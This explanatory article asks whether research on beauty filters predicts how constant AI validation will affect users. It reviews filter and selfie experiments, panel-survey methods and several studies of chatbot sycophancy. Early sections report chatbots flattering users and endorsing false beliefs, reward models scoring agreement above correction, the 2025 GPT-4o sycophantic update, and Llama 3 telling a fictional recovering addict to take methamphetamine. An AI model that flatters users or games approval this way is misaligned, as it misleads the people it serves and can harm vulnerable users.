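# What Beauty Filter Research Predicts About the Harms of Constant AI Validation

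## What are beauty filters and AI validation, and why compare them?

A beauty filter is software that alters a person's own photo or live video towards a standard of attractiveness. Phone cameras and apps such as TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat offer these filters, and psychologists have studied how they affect the way people see their own faces and bodies. Chatbots such as ChatGPT seem to do something similar with words. When someone describes a quarrel or shares a poem, the chatbot often describes that person more favourably than a friend or a stranger would. In July 2025 Lim Sun Sun, a professor of communication and technology at Singapore Management University, compared the two in *The Straits Times* and described both as technology built to please people. If the comparison holds, research on filters might predict how constant praise from AI will affect users.

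### What a filter changes

According to Lim, filters usually enlarge the eyes, sharpen the nose, sculpt the cheeks and chin, lighten the skin, and remove wrinkles and blemishes. Some filters also alter the body. *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self* (Soman, Mishra and Chakladar, 2026) reviews eight studies of altered self-images, including an experiment with a live filter that makes the user look slimmer.

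The individual changes a filter makes can be small. *Researchers have decoded TikTok's viral Bold Glamour filter* (Petrova, 2025) describes how John Toms and colleagues took one plain and one filtered image of each of ten women and mapped nearly a thousand points on every face. The filter widened the jaw, raised the forehead, narrowed the nose and turned up its tip, and many of these changes were less than 10 percent. The lips changed more, with the upper lip growing 25 percent in height and the lower lip 16 percent. The most striking effect was on the skin, where wrinkles, smile lines and the hollows under the eyes faded. The averages are rough because they come from only ten women and a smartphone camera, but they suggest why people find this filter hard to detect.

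Someone who narrows their nose in a photo editor sees both versions and knows which one is real. A live filter tracks the face and applies preset changes to the video as the person moves, so the screen acts as a kind of mirror. The user picks the filter once and may never look at the unedited image. Snapchat introduced this technology in 2015, according to *Face adaptation to artificial filter characteristics*, and most visual platforms soon followed. Older filters tended to glitch when a hand passed in front of the face, but Bold Glamour stays in place.

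Filters that add bunny ears are a different matter. In the studies that Soman and colleagues reviewed, the harm clustered around filters that idealise.

### Validation and sycophancy

Validation means telling a person that their feelings, views, actions or qualities are right or good, whether or not they are. It can be deserved, as when a student has found a real error in a textbook. Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to agree with, flatter or affirm the user more than the case warrants. Outside AI, the word has a slightly different sense. The dictionary entries in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) mostly describe someone who insincerely flatters powerful people to gain something. AI researchers use the word for excessive agreement or praise, mostly without regard to motive, so they don't have to decide whether a chatbot can be sincere.

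Early studies of AI sycophancy looked at agreement with a stated claim, such as a wrong answer to a factual question. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "social sycophancy" for replies that affirm the user's actions, perspective or self-image. This broader kind of sycophancy is the one that resembles a beauty filter. It can occur even when the chatbot disagrees with the user. For example, if a user writes that they think they did something wrong and the chatbot answers that they didn't, it has contradicted them but still told them what they hoped to hear.

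*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for distinguishing support from sycophancy. A reply must meet three conditions to count as sycophantic. The user has to have offered a cue, such as a belief or a view of themselves. The reply has to move towards that cue. In doing so, it has to become less accurate, examine the premise less, or leave out alternatives. Suppose someone writes that a colleague ignored their greeting and must despise them. "That sounds hurtful" is ordinary empathy. "Yes, he clearly has a problem with you" is sycophantic, even if it later turns out to be true, because the chatbot had no grounds for it and left out the possibility that the colleague did not hear. Li, Barry and colleagues have tried the test on only 48 items so far.

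An AI reply can also comfort someone without agreeing with them. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) scored 8,930 replies by the model GPT-5.6 to people venting or asking for advice on Reddit. The behaviours in the replies fell into three groups: soothing the person, offering another way to see the situation, and endorsing the person's own reading of it. Soothing and endorsing were almost uncorrelated (0.04). But readers have trouble telling them apart. Ordinary raters caught only 60 percent of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters had marked. They also found friend-style replies about as helpful as therapist-style ones, although the friend-style replies endorsed more and reframed less.

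That matters because developers train chatbots partly on such judgements. People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to score replies as those people would, and the developer adjusts the chatbot towards high scores. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this makes sycophancy worse. When a user's question contains a false belief, light training of strength β changes the rate of endorsement by approximately β × Cov(A, r), where A is 1 if a reply endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it, and r is the reply's score. The covariance is positive if endorsing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. This can happen because raters favour replies that feel more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. The researchers then had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies per question, and the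 agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of questions. Choosing the top-scoring reply from larger pools increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT's model GPT-4o made it noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) puts part of the blame on a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and adds that users who tried the update before release had liked it. However, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that some sycophancy appears before models are trained on approval. In tests of 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions, models already leaned towards a claim in the prompt before such training,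 while the habit of dropping an answer because the user objects mostly appeared afterwards.

### The self and its standards

Most explanations of why a flattering picture could hurt go back to the theory in *Self-Discrepancy* (Higgins, 1987), which distinguishes three versions of the self. The actual self is the attributes a person believes they have, the ideal self is those they would like to have, and the ought self is those they think they have a duty to have. Ideals and duties can be a person's own or what they believe a parent, partner or close friend wants of them. Falling short of an ideal means that something good is missing, which leads to dejection. Falling short of a duty means that something bad is coming, such as punishment or self-reproach, which leads to agitation.

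| The actual self falls short of | Emotions Higgins predicted | Example |
|---|---|---|
| the person's own ideal | disappointment, dissatisfaction | a man who hoped to look young at fifty and thinks he does not |
| an ideal held by someone close | shame, embarrassment | a son who believes his father hoped for a braver child |
| the person's own sense of duty | guilt, self-contempt | someone who values honesty and has lied to a friend |
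| a duty in the eyes of someone close | fear, feeling threatened | a wife who has broken a promise and expects her husband's anger |

Higgins measured the size of a gap by asking people to list their attributes and comparing the number of mismatches with the number of matches. "Slightly attractive" and "extremely attractive" count as a mismatch. Even a large gap may not hurt until something brings it to mind, which happens more easily if it has come to mind recently or often. An unambiguously pleasant event does not bring it to mind.

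A filter could therefore do harm in two ways, by raising a person's ideal or by reminding them that they already fall short of it. Either way, the pain would probably come later, when they see their unfiltered face in the mirror. Higgins described ideals as the hopes of the person or of people close to them. Soman and colleagues later extended this idea, tentatively suggesting that a filtered image of one's own face can become the ideal.

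People who see a better example may judge themselves worse, which is called contrast, or judge themselves better because they identify with the example, which is called assimilation. A pupil placed among strong classmates may conclude that she is weak at maths, or that she must be good to be there. *A Social Comparison Theory Meta-Analysis 60+ Years On* (Gerber, Wheeler and Suls, 2018) pooled six decades of research and found that contrast was by far the more common response. According to *Perceived similarity determines social comparison effects*, the response depends on a quick first impression of how similar the example is. People who sense a likeness go on to notice more likenesses and judge themselves as closer to the example, while people who sense a difference judge themselves as further from it.

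This account alone doesn't predict how people will react to their own filtered selfies. The image resembles them so closely that assimilation ("I look good") is as plausible as contrast ("I look nothing like that").

### From filters to chatbots

Laid out in steps, the argument for the comparison is short.

1. A beauty filter gives people a flattering version of themselves.
2. A validating chatbot gives people a flattering version of themselves.
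3. Beauty filters harm self-image.
4. Therefore validating chatbots will harm self-image.

Step 4 follows only if the flattery itself causes the harm in step 3, through a process that also occurs when the flattery comes in words. A resemblance isn't enough to show this. Sugar and saccharin are both sweet, but only sugar rots teeth, because the damage comes from bacteria that feed on sugar and the sweetness plays no part.

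Lim's examples point to two different processes. In the filter example, a British TikTok influencer named Mia had grown so used to a beautifying filter that one day she did not recognise her reflection and felt ugly. This is a contrast effect, because she judged her real face against the filtered one. The chatbot example is Pedro, a fictional recovering methamphetamine addict whom researchers created to test Meta's Llama 3. The model advised him to take a small dose to get through the week. Pedro's problem is bad advice, not comparison with a better version of himself.

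The article's best candidate for a mechanism shared by beauty filters and AI validation is probably Lim's warning that people who get used to technology that always complies are setting themselves up for disappointment. Someone used to a filtered face may be disappointed by the mirror, and someone used to a chatbot's praise may be disappointed by an honest friend. But because the second disappointment is with the friend, it predicts loneliness or impatience with other people more directly than a poor opinion of oneself.

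In Higgins's terms, a filter may widen the gap between the ideal and actual selves by raising the ideal. A chatbot that tells someone they behaved well may instead narrow the gap by improving their view of their actual self. Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right. If that is the typical effect, filter research wrongly predicts that validation widens the gap, and validation would have to cause harm in another way, such as by leaving a quarrel unresolved.

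### How studies measure the effects

Telling these possibilities apart takes a few statistical ideas. One is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out scores are within a group. In *A mindset of competition versus cooperation moderates the impact of social comparison*, people who compared themselves with someone better rated themselves 4.76 on average, while those who compared themselves with someone worse rated themselves 4.45, an example of assimilation. The standard deviation was about 0.70, so d is 0.31 / 0.70, or roughly 0.44. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the higher group scores above about two thirds of the lower group. A d of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. It means the average person in the higher group scores above only 58 percent of the lower group, so a single score is a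 poor guide to which group it came from.

The timing of the question also matters. Asking people how satisfied they are with their face right after they close a filter captures a momentary state that may fade within hours. Asking about the past month, and repeating the question six months later, comes closer to capturing a lasting view. Higgins made a similar distinction, attributing temporary distress to a gap that comes to mind today and lasting vulnerability to a large gap that comes to mind constantly.

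Finally, a study can compare different people or follow the same ones. If heavy filter users are less satisfied with their looks than light users, that is a between-person difference, and it may only mean that dissatisfied people use filters more. A within-person difference is when one woman is less satisfied in the months when she uses filters more than usual. Chi and colleagues made a within-person comparison of 14,040 Reddit users who had posted in both venting and advice forums. These users wrote in more all-or-nothing terms when venting (d = 0.66), so the difference cannot come from gloomier people choosing the venting forums. A bad week could still have caused both the venting and the language.

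## What happens when people are shown a beautified image of themselves?

The argument that validation from chatbots will harm self-image starts from the claim that beauty filters do. The most direct way to test that claim is to choose at random who sees a beautified image, so that the groups differ beforehand only by chance, and then ask everyone how they feel. Few of these experiments have used people's own faces, and their results disagree. A slimming filter made American adults more critical of their bodies, while a beauty filter left Chinese students happier with their looks than an ordinary camera did. The effect of virtual make-up depended on how much women already liked their appearance.

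### A slimming filter on one's own face

The clearest experimental evidence of harm comes from *Digitally curated beauty*, by Makenzie Schroeder and Elizabeth Behm-Morawitz (2025). *Social self-comparison* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the idea came from a TikTok video in which a woman digitally shrank her body and described the result as her ideal and her motivation to lose weight. Schroeder wondered whether comparing yourself with an altered version of yourself might do more harm than comparing yourself with other people.

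The two researchers recruited 187 American adults online, mostly white women, with an average age of 36. Of these, 63 put a slimming filter on their own face, 79 watched a video of someone else using the same filter, and 45 used a filter that only tinted their own image blue. The blue tint is a good control because those participants also opened an app and looked at themselves through a filter, so any difference between them and the first group should come from the slimming.

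Dolan reports that people who had slimmed their own face with a filter had more body dysmorphic thoughts, meaning a preoccupation with flaws in their looks, and a stronger wish to lose weight. They also showed more self-objectification, meaning they ranked traits such as weight and attractiveness as more central to who they were than traits such as energy or physical ability. They preferred their filtered image to their real appearance more strongly than the other groups did. Watching someone else use the filter had weaker versions of some of these effects. *Beauty filtered selfies are more damaging than filtered photos of others* (Reynolds, 2025) reports that negative attitudes towards fat people were 11 percent stronger among those who had used the filter.

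Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz also tried to explain these effects with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the difference between groups is explained by an intermediate step, such as comparing oneself with the image. According to Soman and colleagues' summary of the results, comparison explained part of the effect on self-objectification, the wish to lose weight and attitudes to fat people, but not the gap between people's current and ideal bodies or their preference for the filtered image. Body dysmorphic thoughts helped explain all five outcomes, mainly when the slimming group was compared with the blue-tint group.

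That second result is weaker than it looks. The study randomized who used the slimming filter, not who had dysmorphic thoughts, and it measured those thoughts and the outcomes in the same sitting. Wanting to lose weight could therefore have produced the thoughts instead of the other way round. The questions also overlap. One item on the dysmorphia scale reads "If I could look just the way I wish, I would be much happier", and someone who agrees with that will probably also report a gap between their current and ideal body.

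Soman and colleagues rated the experiment against a standard checklist and could not tell how the researchers had assigned people to groups or whether the groups were alike at the start. The researchers also excluded participants who had used a filter other than the one assigned. This is reasonable, but it can create the differences between groups that randomisation is meant to prevent. For example, if people who disliked the slimming filter switched to another, those left in that group would be unusually keen on looking slimmer.

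### A beauty filter that made women feel better

Niu (2021), in *Magic Mirror, Magic Mirror, Am I Attractive*, predicted the opposite result, because women might identify with a better-looking version of themselves. In an older experiment Niu describes, women rated themselves as more attractive after seeing photos of a beautiful stranger if they believed the stranger shared their attitudes or just their birthday. A woman has much more in common with a filtered selfie of herself than those women had with the stranger.

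People may not notice much difference between a beautified image and their real face. Niu also describes experiments by Epley and Whitchurch, who morphed photos of people's faces to make them more or less attractive and asked them to pick out the original. On average, they chose a version more attractive than the real one. When they had to find their own face among strangers' faces, they were quickest to spot the more attractive version.

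Niu studied 205 first-year women students at a university in central China. Niu randomly assigned the first 150 to sign up, 75 to a beauty filter and 75 to an ordinary front camera. The other 55 all got the filter, and Niu used them only to study differences within the filter group. The filter smoothed and lightened the skin, slimmed the face, enlarged the eyes, narrowed the nose and added some make-up. Five other students had picked it from six popular filters because it improved their looks without seeming fake.

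To hide the purpose, Niu told the women that they were testing a selfie app. They held up an iPad to check the light and the camera, did a word-sorting task, and then looked at themselves for another 15 seconds to judge the resolution and colour. Nobody told them whether the camera had a filter, and tape covered the buttons that might have revealed it. Even so, 93 percent of the filter group said that the camera was in beauty mode, compared with 8 percent of the others.

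Women who had seen the filtered image scored higher on appearance self-esteem than those who had seen their ordinary face (3.33 vs. 2.98 out of 5, d = 0.56). They also reported a more positive mood (d = 0.41). But by chance, the filter group had already reported higher general self-esteem a week earlier. Once Niu adjusted for this and for how satisfied the women had been with their looks, the difference in appearance self-esteem shrank to about a third of a standard deviation. Adjusting for the women's usual mood left the difference in positive mood about the same.

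The word-sorting task measured implicit self-esteem, the strength of a person's automatic association between themselves and good things. People with high implicit self-esteem are faster when "me" and "pleasure" share a key than when "me" and "gloom" do. The two groups had similar scores after the women saw themselves, but the filter group had started higher and so fell further, from 0.73 to 0.52, compared with 0.57 to 0.49 for the camera group.

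One explanation is that the filter made women say they felt better while reminding them, less consciously, of a standard they did not meet. Another is regression to the mean. When a group starts with unusually high scores by chance, its scores tend to drop at the next test whatever happens in between. Niu mentions both explanations and does not choose between them. Regression to the mean seems more likely, because the filter group scored high on the first test and the groups ended up level.

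Niu also found that the more enhancement women noticed, the better they felt about their looks. Niu had expected women who noticed a lot of enhancement to benefit less, because the filtered face would seem further out of reach. Perhaps these women saw the filtered image as a sign of how good they could look, or perhaps women who were pleased with the image credited the filter with more enhancement. Either way, noticing a gap between the real and the improved face did not stop women from enjoying the image, which does not fit well with the theory that the gap causes the harm.

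### Virtual make-up in a digital mirror

The gap between how attractive people think they are and how attractive they would ideally like to be can widen because they think less of their real face or because they start wanting a better one. *Augmented self* (Javornik, Marder and colleagues, 2021) had participants rate both separately and used the difference as a measure of self-discrepancy. The study used an augmented-reality mirror rather than a beauty filter. The mirror was a tablet that showed users their face in real time with virtual foundation, mascara, eyeshadow and lipstick. The participants were all women, who came without make-up and had filled in a questionnaire on appearance self-esteem some days before.

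In the first experiment, 111 women at a British university either studied and described their face in the make-up mirror, did the same with an ordinary image on the same tablet, or described their face from memory. Among women who already liked their looks, those who saw the virtual make-up had a wider gap between their actual and ideal attractiveness than those who saw their plain face. They rated their actual attractiveness lower, but their ideal had not gone up. Among women with low appearance self-esteem, the gap was about the same with either image.

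In the more relaxed second experiment, 76 women at a Norwegian business school simply looked at themselves on a tablet, which stayed next to the computer while they answered questions. This time the make-up made no difference to the gap among women who liked their looks. For roughly the third of women with the lowest appearance self-esteem, it narrowed the gap by lowering how beautiful they wanted to be, compared with similar women who had looked at their bare faces.

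Javornik and colleagues had predicted both effects in both experiments, but each produced only one. They suggest that the instructions explain the difference, since only the women in the first experiment had to examine their faces closely. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and 76 women is a small sample for an analysis that depends on differences between subgroups.

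A third experiment, with 123 women in Britain, supported the first. The instructions again directed attention to appearance by asking the women to put together a make-up look they would like to wear. One group saw their chosen colours on their face, another saw a fixed look, and the third saw their plain face. On average, the groups did not differ in how attractive they rated themselves. But among women with high appearance self-esteem, those who saw their face with make-up found it further from their ideal than those who saw their plain face, and the women who felt this way rated themselves as less attractive.

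Javornik and colleagues argue that the make-up bothers confident women in particular because people with high self-esteem are surer of who they are and resist a change to their image, while people with low self-esteem are more open to one. A simpler possible explanation is that a woman who likes her face just thinks the virtual make-up looks bad on her. The researchers had checked beforehand that people found the look appealing, but they also point out that the same make-up can look very different on different faces. A woman who thinks it makes her look worse isn't being flattered, so her reaction is weak evidence about the effects of flattery.

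The three experiments also tested whether filters raise people's ideals, which is one theory of how they do harm. Virtual make-up did not raise the ideal in any of them, and in one it lowered it for some women. The evidence for rising ideals in the review by Soman and colleagues comes mainly from interviews with 18 filter users in India, who described their standards of beauty going up. Those users had used filters extensively for at least a year, whereas participants in the experiments spent a few minutes in front of a tablet, which may be too short to change what someone hopes to look like.

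### Editing a selfie

Editing a selfie takes more effort than switching on a filter, and the person doing it sees both versions. In *Digital selfie editing shows sex specific associations* (Hung, Feldborg and colleagues, 2025), students at Tsinghua University in Beijing took a selfie in a studio and rated their satisfaction with it from 0 to 100. They then used a popular editing app to improve their eyes, nose and mouth, and rated the new version. Among the 88 students included in the analysis, the average rating rose from 54.8 to 66.1, about half a standard deviation. The increase did not differ reliably between women and men.

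Everyone in this study edited their photo, so there was no comparison group. The students also knew they had been trying to improve the picture, which would encourage them to rate it higher the second time. Most importantly, they were rating a picture, and someone can like an edited photo of themselves without feeling any better about their actual appearance.

A second task suggests that people still treat the edited photo as themselves. The students learned to match faces with shapes, for example their own face with a pentagon and a stranger's with a trapezoid. People usually do this more efficiently for their own face, and Hung and colleagues found the same advantage for edited and unedited selfies. This fits Niu's idea that people can identify with an improved image of themselves, although recognizing the image quickly doesn't mean they feel attractive.

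*Selfie-Evaluation* (Felig and Goldenberg, 2023) is the largest collection of evidence on editing. It is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others, and it covers taking, editing and posting selfies separately. People who take and post more selfies tend to feel better about their appearance, while people who edit more tend to feel worse about their looks and about themselves in general. Age and gender made no difference to these patterns.

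In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Felig explains that the analysis covered 55 studies, about three quarters of them correlational. Those studies measured how often people edited selfies and how they felt, so they cannot show whether editing came first. They linked editing to feeling worse about oneself, and the experiments, in which researchers told people what to do, found that editing caused people to feel worse. For taking selfies, the two kinds of study had opposite results. People who choose to take a lot of selfies like how they look, but people who take one because a researcher tells them to end up feeling worse.

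This reversal complicates the result for editing, because people need a selfie before they can edit it, and taking one on instruction is unpleasant in itself. An experiment that compares people who took and edited a selfie with people who did neither would show harm even if the editing had no effect, and could show harm even if the editing helped a little. Isolating the effect of editing requires a comparison group that takes a selfie but doesn't edit it.

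### Idealising and playful filters

There is little research on how people respond to altered images of themselves. Soman and colleagues searched two databases for work published between January 2021 and May 2026 and found 517 separate records, of which only eight studies met their criteria. They count one of the eight, the slimming-filter study, as a randomised experiment, although the eight also include the paper that reports the three make-up mirror experiments. They excluded dissertations, which left out Niu's experiment, where a benefit was found. None of the eight studies measured body appreciation, a positive regard for one's body that goes beyond not disliking it, so none could have found a benefit of that kind.

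Some of the evidence that idealising filters are the harmful ones comes from surveys. Caravelli and colleagues questioned 340 students at San Diego State University. Students who used more appearance-improving filters on TikTok worried more about their looks, as did those who used more "goofy" ones. But many students use both kinds, and when the researchers analysed both together, only the use of appearance-improving filters still predicted worry.

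Another survey asked 536 people in Britain who used face filters on Instagram why they used them. The more people used filters to look like their ideal self, the less they accepted themselves. Those who wanted to show their true self, or to turn into something else entirely, accepted themselves slightly more. As Soman and colleagues point out, everyone in this survey used filters, so it cannot show that beautifying filters are worse than no filters. And in both surveys, people may have chosen beautifying filters because they already disliked their looks.

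The most striking positive result comes from a study of cartoon avatars. Sinlapanuntakul and Zachry had 32 people play games over video calls in groups of four, once showing their real faces and once behind a Memoji, an animated cartoon head that copies the user's movements. Their self-esteem was much higher as cartoons (d = 1.05). This might mean that playful images are good for people, or that staring at your own face during a video call is bad for you and a cartoon lets you stop. The software might also have affected the result, because the cartoon calls used FaceTime and the others used Zoom.

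The conclusion about idealising filters is believable, but its best support is probably still the comparison between the slimming filter and the blue tint, because both groups saw their own face through a filter and only the slimming filter idealised it. None of the eight studies randomly assigned people to a beautifying filter or a playful one, though that experiment would be easy to run.

### Why the results conflict

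| Experiment | What people compared with the altered image saw | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz | their own face tinted blue, or another person's filtered face | their body, their wish to lose weight, their preference for the filtered image | worse with the slimming filter |
| Niu | their own face in an ordinary camera | their appearance and mood | better with the beauty filter |
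| Javornik and colleagues | their own face in an ordinary mirror image | their actual and ideal attractiveness | depended on self-esteem and perhaps on the instructions |
| Hung and colleagues | no separate group; each person rated their unedited photo first | the photo | better after editing |

The choice of control group may explain Niu's result, but it cannot explain why Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz found harm. Niu measured appearance self-esteem only once, after the women had seen themselves, so the filter may not have made anyone feel better than before. If looking at yourself on request is unpleasant, as the selfie-taking experiments suggest, the ordinary camera may have made the women feel worse, and the filter may only have lessened that effect. Implicit self-esteem fell in both groups, which fits this explanation. But in Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz's study, the blue-tint group also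 had to look at their own unimproved faces, and the people with the slimming filter still fared worse.

The questions researchers asked explain more of the conflict. Niu asked women how pleased they were with their appearance at that moment. Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz asked about the gap between participants' current and ideal bodies, their wish to lose weight and their preference for the filtered image. A woman can enjoy how she looks on the screen and for that reason want to be thinner. Researchers also interpret the same answer differently. Hung and colleagues treat people's preference for their edited selfie as greater satisfaction, whereas in the slimming-filter study, preferring the filtered image to the real one counts as harm.

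The filters also differed. Niu's filter obviously improved the face without looking fake. The American study used a slimming filter, which Schroeder described as relatively subtle, along with questions about weight. The participants also differed in age and culture. Niu notes that beauty filters are so common among young Chinese women that her participants may have grown used to them, whereas many participants in the American study had grown up without them. Any of these differences could matter, and we can't separate their effects with only one experiment on each side.

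Attention is a better candidate explanation because it fits both the good and the bad results. Niu's participants were thinking about resolution and colour while looking at themselves, and the Norwegian students in the second make-up experiment were not told to study their faces. Neither group felt worse about their looks, and some women felt better. In the first and third make-up experiments, where the task directed attention to appearance, confident women reacted badly. Participants in the slimming-filter study had answered questions about their body image just before opening the app. Perhaps a flattering image is pleasant at a glance but becomes a standard for comparison when people examine it. A researcher could test this by giving everyone the same filter and varying only the instructions.

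Niu found that the benefit of a beauty filter did not depend on how satisfied the women had been with their looks or on their general self-esteem. This is somewhat at odds with the evidence that virtual make-up may unsettle confident women, possibly because Niu's filter had been chosen to please.

All the experiments with beauty filters and virtual make-up also measured people's reactions too early to catch any disappointment at seeing their ordinary face again. Niu's participants answered straight after looking at the filtered image, and the Norwegian students still had the make-up mirror beside them. Hung and colleagues asked participants to rate the unedited selfie before the editing but not afterwards, when the rating might have dropped. A woman who felt good looking at the iPad but dejected at her bathroom mirror that evening would have counted as someone the filter had helped.

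## Do people who use beauty filters become less satisfied over time?

Experiments with filters last minutes, so they can't show whether months of use leave people less happy with their looks. Surveys of everyday filter use and photo editing are more informative, especially when repeated with the same people. People who edit their photos a lot tend to be somewhat less satisfied with their appearance, and some studies find the same link months later. But people who are unhappy with their looks also go on to edit more, and most of these studies cannot separate the effect of filters from existing differences between people who use them and people who don't.

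### Surveys at a single point in time

*How photo editing in social media shapes self-perceived attractiveness and self-esteem* (Ozimek, Lainas and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 403 Instagram users, mostly women and mostly students. People who used more filters and editing apps rated their own appearance lower, but the correlation was only −0.15, which means that about 2 percent of the variation in ratings went along with variation in editing. Editing was slightly more strongly correlated with self-objectification (0.22) and with comparing one's looks with other people's (0.24).

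The researchers arranged these links in a chain in which editing leads people to objectify themselves and compare their looks, which makes them feel less attractive and so lowers their self-esteem. The data fit the chain, although its total effect on self-esteem was tiny (−0.02). However, everyone answered only once, so the researchers had to assume the order of the steps. Ozimek and colleagues acknowledge that feeling less attractive may instead lead people to edit.

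Something else, such as low self-esteem, may also cause both the editing and the dissatisfaction. *The effects of social media and photo-editing applications on body image* (Bugeja, Spirou and Raman, 2026) compared 169 young Australian women who edited their selfies often, not often or never before posting them. The groups differed in how satisfied they were with their looks, but the difference disappeared once the researchers held self-esteem constant. Perhaps low self-esteem leads women both to dislike their looks and to edit their photos, and the editing does no harm. But if editing lowers self-esteem, holding self-esteem constant would hide real harm. The study surveyed the women only once, so its results fit both explanations.

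Some surveys find no link between photo editing and body image concerns. Sharma and Vidal's *A scoping literature review of the associations between highly visual social media* (2023) cites a systematic review of 22 studies, in which ten found a link, four had mixed results and three found only indirect links. Felig and Goldenberg's meta-analysis found a link on average, though mostly from surveys of this kind.

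### How a cross-lagged panel model works

Questioning the same people twice helps to establish what came first. Suppose a researcher measures women's filter use and their anxiety about their appearance in January and again in July. A cross-lagged panel model predicts each July score from both January scores:

July anxiety = a × January anxiety + b × January filter use + everything else

July filter use = c × January filter use + d × January anxiety + everything else

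The coefficients a and c show how far women keep their places relative to one another, since those who were anxious in January will mostly still be anxious in July. The interesting coefficients are b and d, the cross-lagged paths. Coefficient b shows, in effect, whether heavier filter users were more anxious by July than other women who had been equally anxious in January. Coefficient d shows whether more anxious women used filters more by July than other women who had used them equally in January.

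Researchers usually express the scores in standard deviations. Suppose b is 0.3 and two women were equally anxious in January, but one used filters one standard deviation more than the other. The heavier user's predicted anxiety in July is then 0.3 standard deviations higher. Comparing women who started out equally anxious addresses the simplest objection to a survey, that the heavy users were already more anxious when the study began.

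### The loop between anxiety and filter use

Two studies in China found that dissatisfaction with appearance and photo editing predict each other. *The longitudinal and reciprocal relationships between selfie activities and self-objectification* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2019) followed 767 adolescent boys and girls for six months. Those who edited or viewed more selfies generally became more dissatisfied with their appearance and objectified themselves more. Posting selfies did not have this effect. Adolescents who disliked their faces also went on to edit and view more selfies, but disliking their bodies made no difference.

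These results are more convincing because they are fairly specific. If keen users of social media just became unhappier over time, posting should have predicted dissatisfaction as strongly as editing did. It also makes sense that people who dislike their faces would be the ones to start editing selfies, which mostly show faces.

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media*, surveyed 339 women aged 18 to 35 twice, six months apart. Women who used filters more in the first survey had more appearance anxiety in the second (0.45), with earlier anxiety held constant. Appearance anxiety is a persistent worry that one's looks fall short and that other people will judge them. The relationship also ran the other way, with more anxious women in the first survey using filters more in the second (0.28), holding earlier filter use constant.

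Ma and colleagues suggest this could be a loop. A woman who worries about being judged filters her selfie to make it safer to post. If the reassurance doesn't last, she is still worried the next time she posts, perhaps more so because she has spent time studying her flaws. Bugeja and colleagues' survey is consistent with the first half of this loop. Women who often edited their photos feared other people's judgement more than women who never did, even at the same level of self-esteem.

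In Ma and colleagues' data, though, fear of judgement explained only a small part of the path from anxiety to filter use. They also measured fear and anxiety in the same round, so they could not tell which came first. When they tested the reverse order, with fear leading to anxiety and anxiety to filter use, the indirect effect was larger (0.11 instead of 0.06).

Filter use predicted anxiety (0.45), but so did searching for content about skincare, cosmetics and weight loss (0.38) and posting for likes and compliments (0.50). Women who did one of these things tended to do the others, and the researchers analysed each habit separately. Some of the link between filters and anxiety may therefore be due to seeking likes.

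### Why the loop may not exist

A cross-lagged panel model with two rounds of data compares different people. Because it controls imperfectly for earlier anxiety, it can show filter use and anxiety each predicting the other even if filters have no effect on anyone.

Suppose that some women are lastingly more insecure about their looks than others, and that this insecurity makes them both more anxious and more inclined to use filters. Nothing else connects the two. Each score also contains some chance variation, such as a bad day or a careless answer. Suppose the result is that every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, whether the two scores come from the same round or from different ones. To get b, we take the correlation between January filter use and July anxiety, subtract the part that runs through January anxiety, and divide by the share of the variation in filter use that January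 anxiety leaves unexplained:

b = (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.25 / 0.75 ≈ 0.33

The calculation for d is the same, so the model gives a path of 0.33 in both directions, although neither filter use nor anxiety affects the other. This happens because a single questionnaire measures a woman's lasting insecurity only partly. Her filter use gives a little more information about that insecurity, so it helps predict her anxiety in July without causing any.

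The example is close to the real data, in which the six correlations between anxiety and filter use across Ma and colleagues' two rounds range from 0.46 to 0.58. Lasting insecurity alone could therefore account for the path from anxiety to filter use and much of the reverse path.

Ma and colleagues tested how much this problem might matter. They assumed that 25, 40 or 55 percent of the variation in each score was permanent, and both paths stayed positive each time. But they also assumed that women's permanent anxiety and permanent filter use were only moderately correlated (0.46). In the example above, both come from the same trait, so the test cannot rule that example out. The researchers conclude that they found differences between people, and that their study does not establish that a woman becomes more anxious when she uses filters more. Separating differences between women from changes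 within each woman requires at least three rounds of questions.

The women's average anxiety fell over the six months, from 3.38 to 3.10 on a five-point scale, while their filter use hardly changed. A positive path from filter use to later anxiety therefore doesn't prove that heavy users became more anxious. They may have improved less than the others, which would still be consistent with the loop, because the model only compares the women's anxiety relative to each other.

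Second, filter use in the first round correlated more strongly with anxiety six months later (0.57) than earlier anxiety did (0.47). Normally, the best predictor of people's answers to a questionnaire about a lasting worry is their earlier answers to the same questionnaire. The unusually high 0.45 depends on this pattern, so the pattern needs to appear in another sample before anyone relies on that figure.

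### Smaller effects and null results

Larger collections of evidence suggest much weaker effects over time. *Social media, body image, and the question of causation* (De Valle, Gallego-García and colleagues, 2021) combined ten longitudinal samples with 5,177 people. People who used social media more had a slightly worse body image later, with a Fisher's Z of −0.08, which is practically identical to a correlation of −0.08. If we split people into heavier and lighter users, about 53 percent of the heavier users would later be in the less satisfied half, compared with 50 percent if there were no link.

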